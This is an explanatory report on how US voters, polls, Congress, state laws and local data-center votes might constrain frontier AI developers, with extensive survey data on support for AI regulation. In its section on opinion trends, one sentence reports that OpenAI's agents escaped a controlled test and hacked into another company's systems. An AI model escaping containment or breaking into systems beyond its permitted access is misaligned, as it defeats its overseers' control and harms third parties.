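# Voters, polls and legislators as constraints on AI developers in the United States

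## How voters could constrain an AI developer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers and define them by the computing power they use, their revenue, or both. For example, a House draft of June 2026 covered developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). American voters have no direct say in who runs these companies or what they train or release, so any influence they have comes through officials who need their votes: members of Congress, presidents, governors, state legislators and, for the data centers where the models run, town councils.

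Elected officials disagree over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules for AI. The Trump administration and much of the industry want one national standard. They argue that a patchwork of state rules would hurt growth and endanger the American lead in AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). State lawmakers from both parties, along with consumer and civil liberties groups, reply that states acted because Congress had not, and that a federal law should not override the protections states have written.

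### The chain from voter to developer

Suppose a voter thinks companies should have to test dangerous models before releasing them. Several things must happen for her opinion to change what a developer does. She and many others must really hold the view and give it some weight when they choose a candidate. Politicians must notice, then pass a law or defeat a bill that would remove existing rules. The law must survive attempts to override it in Congress and strike it down in court. Finally, the developer must do something it would not otherwise have done.

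Any of these six steps can fail even if the others hold. If each step had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold about a quarter of the time. The 80% figure is hypothetical, but the example shows why a large majority in a poll is weak evidence that anyone is constraining a developer.

Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue relative to other issues its salience, as distinct from which side they take. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reappraisal of his own book on public opinion, Zaller (2012) draws on research by Gabriel Lenz which found that ordinary partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they make political choices. Opinions about AI acquired this way would appear in surveys but have little effect on votes. Zaller also revives the older idea of an issue public, a group of citizens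 with strong opinions about one narrow subject. A senator may have more to fear from 5 percent of voters who would switch sides over AI than from a large majority that mildly favors testing.

Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when public opinion changes. Agreement between one law and a poll is weak evidence of responsiveness. Matsusaka (2024) notes that direct comparisons find specific policies matching the majority's preference only about half the time, so a single match may be luck.

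### Pressure before anyone votes

Electoral pressure is the influence that expected effects on votes have on a politician's decisions, whether or not voters have yet acted. In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995) distinguished two ways it can change policy in American government. Elections can replace officeholders with people who make different policy, or current officeholders can predict how public opinion will affect them at the next election and adjust in advance, which the paper calls rational anticipation. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson built measures of policy activity for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, and found that policy followed changes in opinion in all four, though to different degrees and through different mixtures of the two mechanisms.

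Politicians can also anticipate opinions that voters don't yet express. The political scientist V. O. Key called these latent opinions, which Rottinghaus explains as dormant until some event triggers them. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time didn't show that voters were so strongly committed, but Kennedy acted as if they were. A legislator considering a vote against AI safety rules might similarly try to guess how constituents would judge that vote if an accident happened later.

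The theory that legislators anticipate voters' reactions can explain too much. If it counts both following the polls and defying them as responses to voters, the latter because voters have latent opinions, then no behavior can count against it. The theory is testable only when politicians differ in how exposed they are to voters. A senator in a close race should change position sooner than one who is retiring, and both should respond more on a recorded vote than on a clause that nobody outside the committee will read.

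### The institutions in between

States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, but the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. When federal law overrides state law, this is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes two forms. Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state law, or courts can infer preemption, either because federal regulation already fills the field, as in nuclear safety, or because the state rule conflicts with federal law or obstructs its purpose.

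Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out that the executive branch can sue states over their AI laws, but only Congress has the power to preempt them. How Congress uses that power matters as much as whether it does. The moratorium, a 2025 proposal to stop or deter states from regulating AI for ten years, offered no federal rules in exchange, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Floor preemption is much milder. It sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a version of it in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A moratorium would take away most of what voters who want strict rules had won in the states, while a floor would preserve it.

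Congress can undo a victory won at the state level. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, recount that Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. The law became a target because the food industry feared that other states would follow Vermont. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins also find that Congress seldom preempts state law without supplying a federal rule, so an override usually requires some bargain with people who want regulation.

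A state law can also be suspended or replaced before a court rules on its merits. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, the Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, writes that the court fully blocked enforcement three days later. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits. Both could be right if the order only put the agreed pause into effect. Either way, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one in May.

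Ending debate on a bill in the Senate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block most federal legislation. Most state bills do not face this obstacle. The 60-vote threshold dates from 1975, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*. The main way around it is budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass certain tax and spending measures. The Byrd Rule limits non-budgetary provisions in such bills and takes 60 votes to set aside, according to Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* (2019).

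The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes it hard for a narrow majority in Congress to erase state AI laws or to impose rules on developers. Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the threshold. The Republican president can also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So voters have more power to keep a rule than to create one, at least at the federal level.

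Governors can also veto AI bills that their legislatures have passed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from AI. In 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a broad AI bill modeled on Colorado's law.

Primaries and super PACs affect whose opinion American politicians fear. In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the general election, and where one party nearly always wins, the primary effectively decides who takes office. Turnout tends to be low, which gives committed minorities extra weight. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI companies can put pressure on legislators by funding super PACs, but this pressure also depends on voters, because candidates fear hostile advertising for its effect on the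 people who see it. Electoral pressure can therefore push politicians away from the majority's view on AI as well as toward it.

### Shorter routes

Local voters can sometimes decide directly on the land and permits for the data centers that frontier models need. All 18 Ohio communities with data-center measures on the ballot in November 2026 voted for limits, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. In one of them, Piqua, voters also recalled three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta. A Kansas measure went further, imposing a ten-year ban on large water-using data centers that only another public vote can reverse, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports. At the state level, Matsusaka counts 23 states where citizens who collect enough signatures can force a vote on a law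 that the legislature and governor have already approved.

Federal preemption threatens local control over data center siting less than it threatens state regulation of AI. In its March 2026 framework, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but proposed leaving the siting of data centers to local authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

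A town can block a data center, but it cannot require safety tests for the model that would have run there, and the developer can look for another town. Applied Digital first considered Fargo, North Dakota, for one campus and then moved the plan to Harwood, a town of about 800, where residents later voted down a measure to slow such projects. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that construction there began less than a month after residents learned of the project. Across the country, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That count may understate the bans' effect, because it leaves out projects that companies never proposed. Many voters objected to higher electricity bills and secretive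 deals, so a ban passed for those reasons is weak evidence that they want to regulate AI models.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a legislature passes an AI safety law that most voters favor. Voters may have had little to do with it.

The most obvious alternative to voter influence is pressure from organized groups. Zaller describes parties as coalitions of "policy demanders", meaning interest groups and activists who care intensely about particular issues and want officeholders committed to them. On his account, parties do not offer policies simply because voters want them. Technology companies lobby for a national standard, while child-safety, labor and civil liberties groups lobby to keep state laws. Whether a bill passes may depend on the balance between them. Polls could distinguish this explanation from voter influence only where the public and the best-organized groups want different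 things.

State officials have their own reasons to resist federal preemption of state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A governor or attorney general who opposes preemption may be protecting the powers of the office, and might do the same on an issue voters didn't care about.

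When voters turn against the president's party over prices or a war, candidates who promised to regulate AI win along with everyone else on their ticket, so their wins may not reflect voters' views on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democratic gains in both Congress and governorships, the pattern a general swing would produce. Showing that AI affected the results would require finding candidates who did better or worse than others in their party because of it.

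Employees and investors can also put pressure on developers from within. Developers compete for scarce researchers, some of whom might leave over safety, and depend on investors who dislike lawsuits and scandals. Outsiders can mistake a safety policy adopted to satisfy either group for a concession to the public.

AI incidents may also move governments without pressure from voters. In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how fast attackers could exploit software flaws, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The same administration had spent months trying to remove state rules. An alarming event can also change public and official opinion at about the same time, so officials can seem to be responding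 to polls when they and the public are both responding to the event.

### What would count as evidence

The most informative cases are those in which voters and a competing influence push for different outcomes. When both push for the same outcome, the result doesn't show which one caused it. Each step between voters and a developer also needs its own evidence. A poll is evidence of what people think, and a signed law is evidence of what legislators did, but neither shows how a company trains its models.

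| Link | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| People hold a view | Answers stay stable across wordings and over time, even when the question mentions costs | Majorities flip with the wording or with a party leader's position |
| The view weighs in their vote | Candidates gain or lose votes over AI compared with others of their party | People call AI important and vote exactly as their party loyalty predicts |
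| Politicians perceive it | Legislators in close races move before those in safe seats or about to retire | Legislators misjudge their districts, or electoral risk makes no difference to their votes |
| A law passes, or a hostile one fails | The outcome follows a change in opinion and goes against well-funded groups | Popular bills die in committee, by veto or short of 60 Senate votes |
| The law survives | The state enforces it after lawsuits and federal bills | Congress displaces it, a court blocks it, or the state weakens it under threat |
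| The developer changes what it does | The company delays, tests or withholds a model when it had planned otherwise | The company publishes a description of its existing practice and carries on |

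## What opinion polls say Americans want

Since 2023, pollsters with different methods and sponsors have found that most Americans want AI to be developed more slowly and want the federal government to do more to regulate it.

Worry about AI and support for regulating it are separate opinions, and people can hold one without the other. In early 2026, 43% of the people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive still said the government had done too little to regulate it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Pollsters also ask which rules people would support, who should write them, and whether federal law should override state law, and a majority on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a majority on another.

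### How worried people are

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

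*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result from a similar question in a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 63% of whom said AI was advancing too quickly. Fewer of Pew's respondents called the pace about right (19%) or too slow (2%). Another 16% were not sure, whereas the AP-NORC figures add up to nearly 100% without such a group. The surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the "too fast" majority does not depend on pushing undecided people to pick a side.

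Americans worry more about AI hacking computers and eliminating jobs than about it ending humanity. In an October 2026 poll of adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of the loss of many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5 asked what could happen rather than how high the risk was, and 62% said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In the same poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said the same of illegal immigration.

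A legislator could respond to many of these worries without regulating the developers of frontier models, for example by funding retraining for people who lose their jobs.

### The trend since 2023

Concern about AI was already widespread in 2023. That July, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to deploying AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up, while 62% were more concerned than excited about AI. *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's June 2026 survey, put the share more concerned than excited at 56%. The institute used a different supplier of respondents the second time, so the drop may not be real, but there is no sign of a surge in concern.

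Two longer series show that opinion of AI improved until 2025 and then worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share who think AI does more harm than good at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. RMG Research asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. "Good" led by one point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025, but the two answers were tied in March 2026, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). Although Gallup's overall figure was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%.

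Some opinions about AI have changed little. The share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humankind was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, even though OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

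The clearest recent shift is growing opposition to data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people twice in 2026, and the share opposing new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within sampling error (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

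If most Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023, growing public support for rules is a poor explanation for a burst of legislation in 2025 or 2026. Either something gave existing public opinion more influence on legislators, or the legislation had other causes.

### Rules in general

In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. In the June–July wave of the Annenberg center's survey, 68% of the 1,320 adults surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much.

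Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18. Forty percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. When asked what regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.

Most of these questions don't mention the possible drawbacks of regulation. The best-known exception is a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The sponsor's interest in competitiveness makes the result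 more convincing than it would be from a group campaigning for regulation. Still, respondents could agree without accepting a drawback they would notice, such as higher prices, because the tradeoff in the question was slower AI development.

Gallup also did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the 80% could include some people thinking of identity theft and others thinking of engineered viruses.

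### Particular rules

The AI Policy Institute asks the most detailed questions about rules for powerful models. Its June 2026 survey covered 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels that people choose to join. Such panels may miss people who don't volunteer for surveys, and weighting only partly corrects for this. The institute also has a stake in the answers, but it usually made respondents choose between a rule and an alternative, and it published the full wording of its questions.

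When asked to choose, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, and 8% preferred no regulation. Similarly, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review. When the institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release as a single proposal, 71% supported it and 13% opposed it. Support was lowest, at 59%, for federal testing of models for national security risks.

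The institute's most quoted number is probably the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." This result is harder to translate into law because the question did not specify a mechanism. The institute lists several quite different things an off switch could mean, from cutting off access to a model to shutting down the data center, and voters who agreed that there should be one did not choose among them.

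Support for testing, at least, also appears in polling by Gallup, which does not share the institute's commitments. In its 2025 survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it. So the public seems to want testing before release, but a law that gave the job to a federal agency would lose some of that support.

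### Who should write the rules

Polls on who should oversee AI seem to contradict each other, largely because they offer different choices. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to pick one overseer from a longer list, and 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. In its May 2026 poll, Fox let people assign responsibility to more than one body, and 54% gave a great deal of it to the tech industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states.

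Many people evidently want both government and industry involved. In Gallup's survey, 54% said the government should make rules for AI companies and 53% said companies should agree on shared rules, while 16% would let each company write its own. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16 to 18, 2026, likewise found that people assigned responsibility to both companies and government (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). But respondents tended not to trust companies to manage AI responsibly on their own, and more of them wanted government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

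Most Americans expect that the government would regulate AI badly. One possible remedy is an agency with some independence from both parties. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Many people prefer federal rules but still oppose preemption. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg center asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent said the federal government, 15% said the states, and a third were not sure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to favor state leadership, although their party traditionally supports states' rights.

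The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about preemption in June. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, the lowest support for any proposal in the survey. Half would let states regulate until Congress passes legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 14% were unsure. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar state regulation.

The institute adds the second and third groups together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That fairly describes what people want while there is no federal law. But one could as easily add the first and second groups and conclude that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress had acted. The second group, about half of respondents, would probably oppose a moratorium that left nothing in place of state laws. They might accept a national standard, but respondents weren't asked how strong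 it would have to be or whether stricter state laws should survive it.

Other polls on preemption come from organizations that have taken a position on it. Demand Progress, which campaigns against preemption, commissioned a survey of 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to work to block Republican efforts to stop states from regulating AI. The question attributes those efforts to Republicans, so some Democrats may have answered out of party loyalty.

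Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between October 26 and November 3, 2026. Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* reports that 76% wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government. A group that supports AI regulation presented the results at a meeting of Democratic strategists. The finding suggests that Democratic primary voters would want state laws to remain in force if Congress passed a federal one, but the poll did not measure the views of Republicans or the country as a whole.

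### Where the parties agree and where they part

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Poll (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | about 75% | about 50% | AP-NORC, September, in Fortune |
| AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
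| Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 77% | Fox News, May |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | AI Policy Institute, June |

Republicans and Democrats are close on specific safety measures and further apart on the pace of AI and the government's record. Part of the gap on the government's record may have little to do with AI. While a Republican is president, saying that the government has done too little also criticizes him, which Democrats will be more willing to do.

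Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support measures framed around security. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI. Democrats are more likely to support international cooperation. In the May Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

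It's less clear whether the parties are drifting apart on the pace of development. In a poll for the Economist that ended on June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). By late September, the gap between the parties in the AP-NORC poll was about 25 points. Between the two polls, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one. Republicans may have followed him, as Zaller's account of partisans adopting their leaders' positions would predict. But different organizations conducted the two polls, and CBS News, which also used YouGov, found in mid-September that views on AI still did not closely follow partisanship. Two polls by the same organization, one before the dispute and one after, would be better evidence of a change.

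Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest were divided between the two. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI. Particle.news' *NBC Poll* reports that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 20% said Republicans would handle AI better and 19% said Democrats. A Fox News poll in April found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, but that leaves almost no one who chose neither party, which was the most common answer in the NBC poll.

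Trump's rating on AI is worse than his party's. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of it. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that his administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all.

Low trust in both parties on AI could lead politicians to take up the issue or to avoid it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, sees "real potential rewards" for a party that convinces the public it has the right approach. But voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to choose a party because of it.

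### The wish to stay ahead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most respondents in the September CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

Americans put safety first when pollsters make them choose between safety and staying ahead in AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" and "responsible" are easy words to agree with. A senator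 opposing a particular AI bill would claim that it hands the lead to China, and the 79% who want to be ahead might listen.

CBS News found that very few Americans would halt AI development completely, and many more wanted to slow it down. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 66% of voters preferred mandatory standards and 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's. A conditional pause gets more support when standards aren't offered as an alternative. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which favors regulation, found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults backed a pause until developers prove advanced AI safe.

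People also see benefits in AI. The Annenberg center found that 57% of respondents expected it to help medical research. Half of the adults in the ABC News poll said AI was good for them personally, though a majority thought it was bad for society. About half of Pew's respondents use chatbots. A law that seemed likely to take these tools away could meet opposition that general poll questions about regulation would not reveal.

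### From a national majority to one legislator

A national poll has very few respondents from any one House member's district. The AP-NORC sample averages about five people for each of the 435 districts. Even for large subgroups, estimates are much less precise than for the full sample. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 adults in June for a Reuters poll, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points for the whole sample and 2.7 for Democrats. Many national polls also cover all adults, including those who never vote.

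Still, a legislator can learn something about her district from national polls when both parties lean the same way. If a district's voters are 70% Republican and 30% Democratic, and each group shares the views of its party nationally, the October Reuters/Ipsos figures imply that about 67% of them would support stricter regulation of AI. Local Republicans may differ from Republicans elsewhere, but they would have to differ a good deal to produce a majority against it. So a legislator in such a district is unlikely to go against most of her constituents by supporting AI rules, and she can't easily cite their views as a reason to oppose such rules.

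If nearly every district has a majority for stricter rules, district opinion can't explain why some legislators vote for those rules and others vote against them.

Majority support in a poll also doesn't show that any legislator would lose a seat over the issue. In a Demand Progress poll, 61% of Democrats said that if a Democrat in Congress favored blocking state AI laws, they would be less inclined to vote for that person. But respondents can say this without having to vote that way. In November the alternative would usually be a Republican, whose position on AI might be no better and with whom they disagree on most other issues.

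## How firm public support for regulation is

Even broad public support for AI regulation could weaken once voters hear the case against it or have to choose between regulation and something they care about more. Ordinary polls seldom detect this because most don't mention the drawbacks.

### Making people choose between proposals

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which avoids part of the problem. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States.

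Each respondent compared two proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. The respondent picked one proposal and rated both, then did the same for eight more pairs. Three of the nine pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

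Suppose someone prefers national safety rules written by the government to international innovation rules written by companies. Her choice doesn't show which of these differences led her to it. But because the features varied at random, the safety proposals as a group had the same mix of government and company rules, and of national and international ones, as the innovation proposals. If people chose safety proposals more often over thousands of pairs, the aim of the rules must be the reason.

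Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a proposal, in percentage points:

| Feature | Seven countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | +12.5 | +16.8 |
| Technology firms rather than government | −2.9 | −2.8 |
| International rather than national | +2.9 | +0.4 (not statistically significant) |

Americans cared far more about the rules' purpose than about who wrote them. The effect of safety as a purpose was even larger in Britain and Germany, at over 20 points, and close to zero in China.

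The 16.8-point gap looks small beside the majorities in ordinary polls, partly because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim could not affect the choice. If the whole gap came from the other 57%, Americans chose safety over innovation roughly 65% of the time when the two competed. That is still less lopsided than the 73% to 23% split when Reuters/Ipsos asked people in September 2026 to choose between safety and staying ahead.

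Careless answers may account for some of the difference. About 44% of the American respondents failed an attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick two specified answers. Across all seven countries, people chose the proposal shown first 56% of the time. Inattention pulls results toward an even split. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among people who passed the check.

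People still preferred safety when they had to weigh it against other features of a law. The experiment didn't test whether they would accept higher prices or lost jobs in exchange, because no proposal included either. Respondents also had to choose one of two proposals, even if they wanted no rules at all. No proposal named a party or politician, so the results can't show what would happen if party leaders took opposite sides.

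Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If the same is true in the United States, a legislator who judges public opinion by the donors and colleagues she talks to will underestimate how much voters care about safety.

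But this comparison pools the seven countries, and it was not part of the study's original plan. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample counted as high-income, compared with 13% of the American sample. Indian and Chinese respondents also had the weakest preference for safety. The elite gap may therefore partly reflect which countries the elite respondents came from.

### The China argument

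Opponents of a real bill would bring up drawbacks that the experiment left out, above all the risk of falling behind China. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, asked about that risk directly. Roughly two-thirds of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and privacy even if that slowed American development compared with China's, according to a news article reposted on a blog, The Greek Courier (2026). In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but that question didn't mention China. Because the questions also differ in other ways, the comparison is only weak evidence that mentioning China lowers support for regulation but leaves a majority in favor.

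Many Americans don't see competition with China as a leading goal of AI policy. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that slightly under half of adults in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll called competing with China extremely or very important for the government, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition with China more weight than Democrats did, so arguments based on that competition probably have the most effect on Republicans.

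A clause in a survey question is a mild version of the argument, though. In a campaign, voters might hear it for months from politicians they trust, without the mention of safety that the survey question includes.

Support for regulation also depends on how dangerous people think AI is, which could change. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning its development, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, but an earlier experiment by Heinrich and Witko, which the paper cites, found that describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Support might therefore grow after a run of accidents or weaken after a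 few quiet years with useful products.

### How the alternatives change the answer

Responses to the Searchlight Institute's poll also depended on the alternatives offered. When respondents chose between regulating AI and banning further research, 62% chose regulation and 18% chose the ban. When they chose between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% preferred no regulation.

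AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a different poll, in which 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. The samples differ, but the main reason for the gap between 34% and 6% is surely that the alternative to no regulation was a ban in one poll and something that sounds moderate in the other. Legislators rarely face either choice. They usually have to decide between a stricter bill and a weaker one, and a poll that offers "no regulation" as the only alternative doesn't show which bill their voters would prefer.

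Navigator Research, a polling project with progressive advisers, tested two statements about data centers. The first, which had a net score of +44, said that the country should build them in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their share. The second, which scored +4, called for slowing or stopping "rampant construction" because data centers drain energy, raise costs and enrich billionaires. Both statements criticize the industry, but the first assumes that construction will continue. A company could cite the first result as support for building, and an opponent could cite it as support for strict conditions.

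Majorities still support regulation when pollsters describe specific measures. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on surveys by a University of Maryland group in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Depending on the place, 66% to 85% of Republicans and 76% to 89% of Democrats supported a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation. Between 71% and 85% of all respondents wanted new AI programs that make important decisions, such as on insurance claims or hiring, to pass a government test before use. Support for letting the government audit programs already in use was lower in some places, but never below 58%.

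These surveys are better evidence about individual legislators than a national poll is, because they measured opinion in the districts where seats are most at risk. But the program chose policies that earlier surveys had found popular with both parties, so the results don't measure support for more contentious ones. A test for hiring software would also affect many employers and insurers, and might barely change how a frontier developer trains its models.

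### AI against other issues

Even a firm opinion has little effect on elections if voters care more about other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, shortly before the November elections, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, about level with gun policy and well behind the economy, which 84% called very important.

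Respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, which makes the 44% less impressive. The figures for all 16 issues add up to an average of about eight very important issues per voter. This kind of question measures whether people think an issue matters at all, and it provides little evidence of what they would do if a candidate they agreed with on AI disagreed with them on health care.

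AI does much worse when voters have to rank it against other issues. Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to name the biggest issue facing the country and then the second biggest. One percent named AI first and 3% named it second. In the July edition, published by Puck (2026), 2% named it first and 2% named it second. In both months, about 45% put the cost of living first or second.

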